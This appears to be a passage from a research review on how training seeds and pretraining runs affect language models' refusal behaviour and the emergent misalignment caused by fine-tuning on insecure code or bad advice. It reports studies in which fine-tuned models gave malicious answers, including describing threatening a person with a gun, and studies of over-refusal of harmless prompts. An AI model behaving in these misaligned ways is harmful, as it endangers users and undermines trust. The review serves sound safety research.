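Smaller models take far less compute to pretrain, but the compute needed for later stages falls more slowly with size. Post-training and testing a model took Chang and colleagues 32 H200-hours at 1 billion parameters, 21 at 300 million and 16 at 150 million. The larger risk is that small models behave differently from large ones. In two of Van der Wal and colleagues' 50 runs, the loss suddenly spiked and performance dropped. Both were at 410 million parameters, the largest size, and none of the 40 smaller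 models showed this problem. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, since both would occur at the largest size about 4% of the time even if size made no difference.

Small models can also be too weak for the test. Van der Wal and colleagues saw large variation in measures of gender bias, but suspected that it came from poor tests rather than real differences between models. Capability tests have a similar problem when models score near chance. Madaan and colleagues' models scored 26% on a standard multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, with an average standard deviation between seeds of 0.57 points. When the models completed the question with the text of an answer instead of picking a letter, they scored 37% and the standard deviation fell to 0.22 points.

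If R runs share the first fraction f of training and then fork, they take as much compute as f + R(1 − f) full runs, instead of R. Ten forks from the halfway point take the compute of 5.5 runs, and ten from the 90% point take that of 1.9. But comparing forks can't reveal variation that arose before the split. If forking at the halfway point reduced a disposition's variance between runs by 63%, as it reduced disagreement in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' small models, even unlimited forks from one halfway point would estimate a recipe's mean no more precisely than 1.6 independent runs. Late forks are much better suited to testing the effect of the last part of training, as Lu and colleagues did.

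Repeating only post-training misses the effect of the base run, which can account for most of the variation in which prompts a model refuses. It also misses variation from any part of post-training that the seed doesn't change. In the subliminal learning replication, the seed changed the adapter's initial weights and the order of the examples, but all five students of a given trait learned from the same teacher outputs. The error bars therefore don't cover the chance that a different set of outputs would have carried the trait more strongly or weakly.

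**Sequential stopping.** Researchers can train in batches and stop once the answer is precise enough. Stopping as soon as a result becomes significant, however, makes false positives more likely. With five equally spaced looks at the data, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. Testing each look at the 1% level keeps the total below 5%. Stopping at the first bad run proves that the outcome can happen, but one divided by the number of runs then overestimates its frequency on average. If the true rate is 10%, this estimate averages 26%. Sumit and colleagues added seeds as computing time became available and left the method with the 0.9% run at three seeds, partly because they considered the failure decisive. They rightly advise against treating that method's standard deviation as a precise estimate.

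Stopping unpromising runs partway saves little compute. Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict from weight statistics which of their largest models would become outliers, and needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict this reliably. Stopping a run at that point would save at most 16% of it.

**Shorter tests** usually save too little to justify the added noise when training is expensive. Madaan and colleagues evaluated a model on 13 benchmarks in 28 GPU-hours, 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain it. When they cut a commonsense test from about 10,000 questions to 100 carefully chosen ones, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points. Nearly all of the increase is measurement noise, which would hide any real difference between the runs.

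**More efficient training code.** Chang and colleagues' change to how the software divided work among GPUs, which left refusals practically the same, reduced post-training from 66 to 30 H200-hours per model. They also tried running two jobs at once on the same GPUs, which nearly doubled throughput under the old settings, but rejected this because the training loss in four of six test runs strayed further from the reference runs than their tolerance allowed. With only one pair of reference runs, they could not tell whether sharing the GPUs had affected training or the tolerance was too strict.

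## Refusal across pretraining and post-training seeds

Repeating a model's fine-tuning with a new seed usually changes its refusal rate on harmful requests by a few percentage points. Repeating its pretraining can also change which requests it refuses. The evidence on pretraining comes mainly from one study of 150 small models. The judge used in that study misclassified many refusals as compliance.

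Most studies of refusal train each model once. *SHARD* (2026), which tests a training method meant to keep models both safe and helpful, reports that retraining from several seeds was beyond its compute budget. It instead sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts from a fixed model, and notes that this cannot replace retraining. Resampling measures only the kind of noise that Larsen found in unchanged models.

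### Repeating only the fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how much the seed matters when an existing model is fine-tuned on harmless data, which earlier studies had found can weaken refusals. They used two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, and two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 examples each. For every combination of model and dataset, they trained LoRA adapters with five seeds and saved a copy after each of five epochs (passes through the data). Each copy answered 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The harmfulness score is the share of requests on which, according to a judge, the model gave substantial help.

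Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every case, regardless of the seed, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. The largest gap was for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fraser and colleagues attribute this gap to the seed, but they give it as an example of results at temperature 0.7, where sampling noise adds to the differences between runs.

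With 440 requests and a score near 0.77, that noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.02. The scores of five copies of the same model would then span about 0.05 on average, and would span 0.09 or more only about 1% of the time. However, the 0.09 span is the widest of 20 conditions at that temperature (two models, two datasets and five epochs). If the conditions were independent, noise at its upper limit would produce at least one span that wide about a fifth of the time. The true noise is probably smaller. Fraser and colleagues also tested a single fine-tuned model five times at each epoch, which is the right way to measure the noise, but they did not subtract that noise from the spread between seeds.

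A smaller comparison by López-Ávila and colleagues, who studied refusal of political persuasion, gives firmer evidence of a seed effect. They repeated three versions of the training with a second seed and compared the two runs after each epoch. Refusal of harmful political requests differed by up to 4.1 points. This test has 6,000 prompts, so sampling noise gives such a difference a standard deviation of less than 1 point, and the gap is too large to be noise even as the largest of 35 comparisons. Refusal of safe prompts differed by up to 8.0 points, but that test has only 250 prompts, so the noise could have a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points. They treat their two seeds as a sensitivity check and do not claim to estimate the variance.

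Seeds matter less when the effect is large. In the same work, adding harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones cut unnecessary refusals on such prompts from 33% to 4%, a far larger change than any difference between seeds. Fraser and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Llama models were slightly more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run could have concluded the opposite.

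Several features of Fraser and colleagues' experiment limit what it can show:

- They describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the versions they name are the plain base models. If those are the ones they used, some of the low scores before fine-tuning may come from models that were not following instructions at all.
- There was no separate test of competence, so the scores cannot distinguish a change in willingness from a change in ability.
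- They used one set of requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports an 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on mathematics problems that was less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on another benchmark.

The rise in harmfulness may also not extend to commercial fine-tuning services. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca with five seeds, the models were on average safer than the original, although the scores varied widely. OpenAI's logs recorded a safety evaluation during fine-tuning, so the result cannot be attributed to the data alone.

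### Which requests a model refuses

To see what a new pretraining run changes, Chang and colleagues compared 150 models built on DataDecide's 1-billion-parameter base models. The models cover 25 corpora, with three pretraining seeds per corpus and two post-training seeds per base model. Each model answered 6,226 prompts 20 times, and WildGuard, an open model, labeled the refusals. The main results concern the 3,212 adversarial prompts (jailbreaks).

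Here, a model's disposition profile is its non-refusal rate on each prompt. The table shows the average correlation between two models' profiles, after Spearman's correction for sampling noise.

| Prompts | Same base model, new post-training seed | Same corpus, new pretraining run | Different corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Adversarial, with a second judge | 0.987 | 0.842 | 0.815 |
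| Plain harmful requests | 0.990 | 0.890 | 0.861 |
| Harmless | 0.987 | 0.867 | 0.844 |

On adversarial prompts, a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the corpus as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The drop from a new run was between 0.145 and 0.209 for each of the 25 corpora. Every pair of models that shared a base model agreed more closely than any pair from different runs on the same corpus.

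The correlations imply that roughly 78% of the variance in a profile is common to all the models, because some prompts are harder to refuse than others. The pretraining run accounts for about 17%, the corpus for 3% and the post-training seed for less than 2%. Much of the agreement between runs therefore comes from the prompts rather than the models. On 1,212 of the adversarial prompts, Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effects of each request and each framing. Models with the same base still correlated at 0.946 on what remained, but models from different runs on the same corpus correlated at only 0.421.

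The profiles are distinctive enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and looked for its closest match among the models trained with the other post-training seed. The match came from the same run all 75 times, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Identifying the corpus of an unfamiliar run was much harder. They got 24 out of 50 right, compared with about two expected from guessing.

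These differences are statistically clear but rarely amount to opposite behaviour. On about 0.2% of the adversarial prompts (roughly seven), one of two models from different runs on the same corpus complied at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%. On the 10% of prompts that one model refused least, a model from another run complied about 7% less often in relative terms. A new run mostly changes how often models refuse prompts that they sometimes refuse and sometimes answer.

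### How often a model refuses

The corpus matters much more for the average refusal rate than for the profile. After correction for judge errors, the corpus accounted for 49% of the variance in average non-refusal on adversarial prompts, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The 95% intervals are wide (12% to 70%, 16% to 59% and 11% to 37%, respectively), so the order of the three is uncertain. The order also changes with the judge and the prompts, as the uncorrected figures show.

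| Prompts and judge | Corpus | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, WildGuard | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Adversarial, second judge | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Plain harmful requests, WildGuard | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Harmless, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

A pretraining run can have a large effect on the refusal profile but little effect on the average because its effects partly cancel. It makes refusal more likely on some prompts and less likely on others, while a change of corpus tends to shift many prompts in the same direction. Chang and colleagues post-trained the three base models from one corpus with four seeds each. The average non-refusal rates on adversarial prompts were 48%, 49% and 49% for the three pretraining runs, but their profiles correlated at only 0.79 to 0.83.

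The same three runs also differed on harmless prompts. Models from one run refused about 39% of them on average, compared with 28% and 32% for the other two. Many of these prompts look dangerous on the surface, so the rates are higher than in ordinary use. The runs shared a corpus and a post-training recipe, yet their rates of unnecessary refusal differed by up to 11 points. A test with only harmful requests would have missed this difference.

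Chang and colleagues estimate that the post-training seed alone gives average non-refusal a standard deviation of 2.1 points. With sampling noise of 2 points, the upper limit for 440 requests, five runs would typically span nearly 7 points. If fine-tuning seeds matter about as much in Fraser and colleagues' experiment, their 9-point span is unremarkable, because it is the largest of many spans.

### The particular run matters more than its seed

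The models with different pretraining seeds also came from different runs, so the comparisons so far cannot show whether the seed itself determines the profile. Chang and colleagues tested this by repeating one pretraining run twice with the same seed. If the seed determined the profile, models from the reruns should have agreed with the originals about as well as models that share a base agree with each other.

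Repeating pretraining with the same seed did not produce models as similar as those sharing a base. Across the original and the two reruns, the average correlation between models from different runs was 0.844, with a 95% interval of 0.835 to 0.853. On the same corpus, the average was 0.814 for models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for models with the same base, so using the same seed closed only about 18% of the gap between those averages.

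Even this small benefit is uncertain, because the interval again covers only the choice of prompts. When Chang and colleagues left out one base model at a time, they got a standard error of 0.023 for the average agreement between different seeds, so an advantage of 0.030 could easily be chance. On harmless prompts, runs with the same seed agreed less than runs with different seeds (0.819 compared with 0.851).

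The two runs that combined one model's initial weights with another's data order also suggest that sharing either makes little difference. The average correlation was 0.822 for models that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 for those that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for those that shared neither. These comparisons mixed hardware. In the few that used only Chang and colleagues' own machines, the correlation was 0.834 with shared initial weights, 0.818 with a shared data order and 0.815 with neither. The higher figure for shared initial weights may have nothing to do with sharing them, because the run that did so also correlated more strongly with every other base model.

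Models agreed closely only when their post-training started from the same finished weights. Reusing the pretraining seed does not reproduce those weights. After 2,500 of the 69,369 pretraining steps, the weights of the first same-seed rerun were already 86% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. Networks with distant weights can behave alike, so this does not show when the refusal profile diverged. Determining that would require forking runs from several checkpoints.

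### Judging a corpus by one model

Someone choosing between two corpora might train one model on each and keep the corpus whose model refuses more harmful requests. Chang and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of average non-refusal at 3.5 points between corpora, 2.7 between pretraining runs on one corpus, and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Sampling adds only 0.15 points because each prompt is answered 20 times. The pretraining and post-training variation together give a single model's result an error of 3.44 points.

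Using four post-training seeds on one base model reduces the error to 2.93 points. Using one seed on each of two base models reduces it to 2.43 points, and adding a third base model reduces it to 1.99. Reaching an error of 1 point would take about 12 base models.

The reversal rate between single models was 23.4% overall, but 14.8% for pairs of corpora whose averages differed by at least 2 points. It ranged from 45% for the most closely matched pairs to under 1% for those furthest apart. These figures are probably slightly too low, because each single model is also included in its corpus's six-model average.

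The choice of judge also matters here. With the second judge, the standard deviation between corpora was only 1.7 points, smaller than that between pretraining runs (2.4) or post-training seeds (1.8). If all these effects are normally distributed, comparing one model from each of two corpora would put the corpora in the wrong order about a third of the time.

### The judge's errors and the check against human labels

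The average non-refusal rate on adversarial prompts was 0.528 according to WildGuard's labels. Two authors labelled 400 responses from across the 150 models without seeing those labels. WildGuard had labelled nearly all the responses they considered compliant as non-refusals, but they agreed with only 53% of its non-refusal labels. Correcting for these errors lowers the average to 0.278, with a 95% interval of 0.230 to 0.324.

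This correction uses the same two factors for every model, one for each source of adversarial prompts. It would be wrong if the judge made more mistakes on models trained on some corpora than on others. Chang and colleagues tested for this and found no clear difference, but with only about 16 labelled responses per corpus, the test could have missed a large one. There is some reason for concern, because the corpus's share of the variance fell from 51% to 23% when the second judge replaced WildGuard. Part of the corpus's apparent effect on refusal rates may come from differences in response style that cause WildGuard to mislabel responses.

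Two models with the same base write very similar responses, so the judge is likely to make the same mistakes on both. These shared mistakes would inflate the profile correlations, and Spearman's correction would not remove the inflation.

As a check, the authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models, built from two base models with two post-training seeds each. Each model gave three responses to each of 100 adversarial prompts. With the human labels, refusal profiles correlated at 0.635 for models with the same base and 0.479 for models with different bases, a difference of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). WildGuard's labels gave a difference of 0.203 on the same responses. All these correlations are lower than the earlier ones because three responses per prompt leave a lot of sampling noise, which the check did not correct for.

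The check is good evidence that the judge did not create the whole difference, but much weaker evidence about the difference's size. The interval for how much the judge inflates it runs from −0.060 to 0.157, and the upper end is as large as the human result. The human labels also involved a lot of judgement. The two authors disagreed on 332 responses and settled these by discussion, and the final label matched that of the author who had registered the study's prediction about twice as often as the other's. But the difference does not depend on how they settled these cases, because each author's original labels also showed a clearly positive difference (0.144 and 0.124).

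This check used only two pretraining runs, both on the same corpus. It supports the claim that a new run changes the profile, but it does not test the claim that the corpus adds little.

### How far the results extend

Pretraining runs also differed in smaller models. On one corpus, a new run lowered the profile correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The smaller drop at 1 billion doesn't justify extrapolating to a smaller effect in large models. When Chang and colleagues scored whether responses were harmful instead of whether they were refusals, the difference rose from 0.064 at 150 million parameters to 0.165 at 1 billion. The smallest models also failed to refuse 78% of the adversarial prompts by WildGuard's count, which left less room for their profiles to vary.

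All 150 models went through the same post-training recipe, which used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. On one corpus, Chang and colleagues replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the SFT data with examples from other public sources, and the effect of a new run was practically unchanged, at 0.178 compared with 0.175. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of the original safety examples. This test does not show what would happen with much more safety training, or with a method such as GRPO.

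The small effect of the corpus may partly reflect which corpora were in the study. The 25 corpora are variants of five source collections, with different filtering and mixing. The one that stood out contained only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated as most educational. Models from different runs on that corpus correlated at 0.794 with each other but at only 0.647 with models from the other corpora, so here changing the corpus mattered nearly as much as changing the run. Pretraining text chosen to teach refusal, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment with the last part of pretraining, could have a larger effect than a choice between general web collections.

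The models were also weak at refusing. As measured by WildGuard, the twelve models from the main corpus failed to refuse between 22% and 30% of plain harmful requests. It is unknown whether two pretraining runs would still produce different profiles in models that refuse nearly all such requests.

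## Misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning, measured across seeds

Fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes seems to make a model broadly misaligned with one seed but not another. In a comparison of open models, this happened to three of the eleven with alignment scores for two seeds. Measurement noise could explain most of these differences. When the training data have a stronger effect, as bad medical advice does, misalignment tends to appear whatever the seed, but its degree, timing and form may still differ between runs.

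### How researchers measure emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Training on secure code did not have this effect. The effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot be the cause.

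Many later studies use their scoring method. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they selected afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Both figures are averages, so neither shows how much individual runs differ. Selecting questions after seeing the answers can also make equally misaligned runs look different.

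Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found a similar gap when they repeated the GPT-4o experiment. The model trained on insecure code scored lower for alignment than the one trained on secure code, by 11.7 points on the eight questions and 6.5 points on the 48. Even among the eight, the difference ranged from 32 points on a question about the model's wish to 2 points on a user's complaint about her husband.

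The measured misalignment rate also depends on the judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and different rules for scores that fall exactly on a threshold, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Researchers who scored two replicate runs months apart with different versions of a judge could easily mistake such a shift for an effect of the seed.

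Low rates are also hard to interpret. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on harmless but odd data, either unpopular aesthetic tastes or toilet humour, about 5% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Some of these answers may only seem misaligned because of their style. For instance, a model fine-tuned on fiction may answer a serious safety question as if telling a story, and a judge may count the answer as harmful.

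### Twelve open models and two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using LoRA and 5,400 examples. They used two seeds for each model, but the alignment scores for Llama-3.1-8B's second seed are missing.

Their test has 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, one model completed this sentence by ending the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun. Each fine-tuned model completed every sentence three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). The effect of insecure code is the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's, so a positive number means insecure code made the model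 less aligned.

| Model | Effect with seed 100 | Effect with seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |
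| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.22 (p = 0.287) | +0.18 (p = 0.387) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | +0.29 (p = 0.289) | +0.24 (p = 0.376) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.28 (p = 0.274) | +0.28 (p = 0.265) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.11 (p = 0.732) | +0.35 (p = 0.299) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 (p = 0.151) | −0.48 (p = 0.653) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.07 (p = 0.853) | no result |

Two models were significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three only with seed 200. Six models never showed the effect according to the paper's text, but seven according to its main table. The difference is Llama-3.1-8B, which has alignment scores for only one seed and showed no effect with it.

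### Significance with one seed only

The inconsistent results for the three models do not by themselves show that chance in training decided whether they became misaligned, because two runs with the same true effect will often fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting the effect in each run, exactly one of two runs will be significant 32% of the time. If the chance is 50%, this will happen half the time.

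With seed 100, Llama-3.1-70B had an effect of +0.99, which just missed significance. Qwen3-235B had almost the same effect with that seed, +1.02, and counts as misaligned. The two results differ mainly in how precisely they were measured.

Dividing each effect by the z-score that matches its p-value gives an estimate of its standard error. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the standard errors are about 1.06 and 0.89 points. If all 720 completions from each model had counted, the standard errors could not have exceeded 0.26 points, even with the most widely spread scores possible. They are probably larger because Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions that the judge marked as code. An error of 1.06 points suggests that at least one of the two models being compared had fewer than 50 completions left.

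The right test is whether the two effects differ from each other:

- For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the difference between seeds is 0.95 points with a standard error of 1.38, which gives p ≈ 0.49.
- For Llama-3.1-70B, p ≈ 0.14 if both effects have the same standard error.
- For Qwen3-30B-Base, p ≈ 0.07 on the same assumption.

None of the three is convincing evidence that the seed mattered. The clearest difference between seeds is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as unaffected. Fine-tuning on insecure code made it slightly worse with one seed and slightly better with the other (p ≈ 0.005). Even this is borderline evidence, because it is the most extreme of about ten comparisons.

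### How large the spread between seeds is

Half the squared difference between two runs estimates the variance between runs. Averaging this over the first five models in the table and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.66 points on the 10-point scale. With only five pairs, the 95% interval is about 0.4 to 1.6.

This figure probably overstates the training variance. The five models were chosen because they had at least one significant result, so pairs in which one run happened to score high were more likely to be included. Using all eleven pairs gives 0.53. Both figures include measurement noise, and each effect depends on two fine-tuning runs, one on secure code and one on insecure code. If the two kinds of run vary equally, the standard deviation for a single run is the total divided by √2, or 0.47 points for the five models.

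For seven of the models, the p-values are precise enough to estimate the noise in both effects. Noise alone should produce squared differences between seeds that add up to about 4.7, but the actual sum is 2.7, so subtracting the noise leaves a negative variance estimate. However, two models with very imprecise estimates dominate these sums. A test that weights each model by its precision gives p ≈ 0.11 for the hypothesis that seeds make no difference. Adding Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base, again with equal standard errors for both seeds, lowers this to about 0.05. There may well be some training variance, but the study is too small to measure it.

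The table also shows that the effect was larger with seed 200 in all five affected models and in eight of the eleven overall, by an average of 0.47 points (p ≈ 0.03 in a paired test). This is only weak evidence, because the test was chosen after seeing the pattern. One possible explanation is that each seed put the training examples in the same order for every model, and one of the two orders happened to cause more misalignment.

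The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. Schreiber and Goldstein had a second judge score 100 completions, and the two judges' scores differed by 2.27 points on average. In this sample, the insecure-code completions scored higher for alignment than the secure-code ones, by 1.04 points with the first judge and 0.54 with the second. This does not contradict the main result, because they chose the sample to include similar numbers of low, middle and high scores. For the same reason, the check cannot show whether the effects in the table would be the same with another judge.

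### Differences in timing can look like differences in outcome

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints throughout the roughly 40 training steps. For each run that ended up misaligned, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than the secure-code model, and measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the insecure-code model had learned by then.

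| Run | Last step without significant misalignment | Share of the coding skill learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 99% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill before misalignment became detectable. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend early stopping, which means ending training once the model has learned the task.

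Runs can reach the same outcome at different times, which matters for a replicate study. If training had stopped at step 24, Qwen3-235B would have been significantly misaligned with seed 200 but not with seed 100, and a researcher might have concluded that the seed determined the outcome. By the end of training, the effects were nearly equal, at +1.21 and +1.02.

The same could be true of the three models that were misaligned with only one seed. In each, misalignment became detectable only within the last 12 steps. The other seed may have been just a few steps behind, and longer training would show whether it caught up. Researchers can also compare runs at the same training loss or skill level instead of the same step. That would not remove the whole difference for Qwen3-235B, since one run had learned 97% of the skill without detectable misalignment and the other only 75%.

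These dates are noisy. A checkpoint counts as safe if the difference is not significant, so an imprecise measurement makes a model look safe for longer. By this standard, Llama-3.1-70B with seed 100 was still safe at the end of training, with an effect of +0.99.

The two seeds of Llama-3.1-70B ranked in the opposite order on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. With seed 100, which had looked better on the alignment test, truthfulness was significantly worse at every checkpoint after step 12, when the model had not measurably learned the coding task. With seed 200, this happened only after step 32. Schreiber and Goldstein describe two patterns of learning, one in which a model becomes untruthful as it learns the task and another in which it learns the task first. Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base each showed one pattern with one seed and the other pattern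 with the other seed. Either the pattern depends on the run, or the measurements are too noisy to identify it.

### Low rates with three seeds

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code with three seeds. Each run gave 400 answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The misalignment rates were 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75% after 180 steps, and 5.25%, 4.25% and 2.25% after 375 steps.

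The highest final rate is more than twice the lowest, but these rates come from only 21 and 9 misaligned answers. The standard deviation of the final rates is 1.5 points, and sampling noise alone could account for up to 1.0 point. A test for any difference among the three runs gives p ≈ 0.08. The run with the lowest rate at step 180 no longer had the lowest rate at step 375.

Nadaf's control models, trained on the same code presented as educational material, gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, which is no better than the insecure-code models. The expected effect of the training data did not appear in this setting, so the study provides little evidence about how that effect varies between seeds.

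Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, trained many more models but had the same problem with low rates. Cundy fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model at 18 LoRA ranks, which set the size of the add-on matrices, with three seeds per rank, or 54 runs in total. Misalignment was highest at a rank of around 50, but the overall rate was only about 2%, and most of the misaligned answers came from two questions. With only three noisy runs per rank, a middle rank could have come out highest by chance.

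Two other features of the experiment could have affected the curve. Above rank 192, Cundy stored the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, so the training setup changed along with the rank. Models that learned the task better also answered with code more often. The judge tended to rate those answers as incoherent, which removed them from the count. A seed that happens to produce more code could look better aligned for the same reason.

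### Evidence that different runs reach the same result

Results are much more consistent across seeds when the data cause strong misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. Each kind had separate datasets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They also used secure and insecure code, which brought the total to 26 datasets. They trained on each dataset with three seeds, producing 78 models.

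Every incorrect dataset caused significant misalignment, and the correct ones did not. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter judge than Betley and colleagues did, and they checked samples of the misaligned answers by hand. These results are good evidence that the data, not the seed, determine whether GPT-4o becomes misaligned in these conditions. But three seeds per dataset are too few to estimate how much the degree of misalignment varies between seeds, or to find an outcome that occurs in one run in 20 on a particular dataset.

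Other results also suggest that the outcome depends less on chance when the dataset is strong. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became significantly misaligned. Some of this misalignment may be a direct result of the training, since both the advice and the test concern human safety. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that nine models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all became misaligned with every dataset tested. Even a 1-billion-parameter Llama gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time.

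Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine what fine-tuning changed inside the model. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. One feature, which they associate with a toxic persona, was active in all of the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

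A small experiment tested whether such changes depend on the seed by fine-tuning one Llama and one Qwen model three times each. Of the 200 features that changed most in a run, 145 were the same in all three Llama runs and 158 in all three Qwen runs. Ten features in each model were already known to be related to misalignment. In Llama, all ten were in the top 200 in every run. In Qwen, only five were in the top 200 in every run, and nine were in at least two. The cut-off at 200 is arbitrary, so a tiny change could drop a feature from the list. The overlap is far from proof that the runs produced similar dispositions, because any fine-tuning on the same text could change many of the same features, including those for its topic and style.

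Nadaf offers a stronger test by intervening on the model. Nadaf identified a small set of directions in the original model's internal activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% across three seeds to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. All the runs therefore seem to have relied on something already in the model before fine-tuning. But the intervention also prevented the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, so it may have blocked the harmful training as a whole, not just its spread to other topics.

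**No better solution at the same loss.** In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to make training reach a different result by varying how the learning rate rose and fell. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using 29 learning-rate schedules according to the conference abstract. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned. A large gap would suggest that a model can learn the financial advice without becoming as broadly misaligned.

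This comparison avoids much of the timing problem, because a run cannot look better aligned just by having learned less. The largest gap in alignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, depended strongly on the number of questions about harmful behaviour:

| Questions in the test | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 points |
| 50 | 9.1 points |
| 100 | 4.1 points |
| 320 | 1.5 points |

With all 320 questions, the loss also predicted alignment well (correlation 0.84). Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the schedules led to a meaningfully better solution.

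Sampling noise alone does not explain the larger gaps on short tests. Each run answered every question 100 times, so with 24 questions, the noise in a run's average has a standard deviation of at most about 1 point, far too small to explain a gap of 14 points. The runs, or the way the judge scored them, must have differed on those questions, and the differences cancelled out over the longer test. Refusal shows a similar pattern across pretraining runs, which have similar averages but different profiles. A study that uses only a few questions could therefore find large and repeatable differences between runs that are equally misaligned overall.

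The experiment used one model and one dataset, and varied the schedule instead of the seed. It is good evidence that the average misalignment in this setting is hard to shift without changing the data, but it does not measure variance between ordinary replicate runs.

Fine-tuning may reach general misalignment more easily than a narrow solution in which the model gives bad advice only on the training topic. Zhang and colleagues cite an explanation by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who compared the two. The general solution was more efficient, meaning a smaller change to the weights achieved a given loss, and more stable, meaning small disturbances to the weights raised the loss less. Training would therefore tend to find it from many starting points and with many data orders.

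This argument can explain why runs on bad advice agree, but it compares two types of solution and does not measure how often training finds each. It also fits the insecure-code results less well, since most of Schreiber and Goldstein's models learned to write insecure code without becoming detectably misaligned. The balance between the two solutions may depend on the data and the model. The seed would be most likely to matter in any cases where the two are nearly equal.

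### Response length and apparent hysteresis

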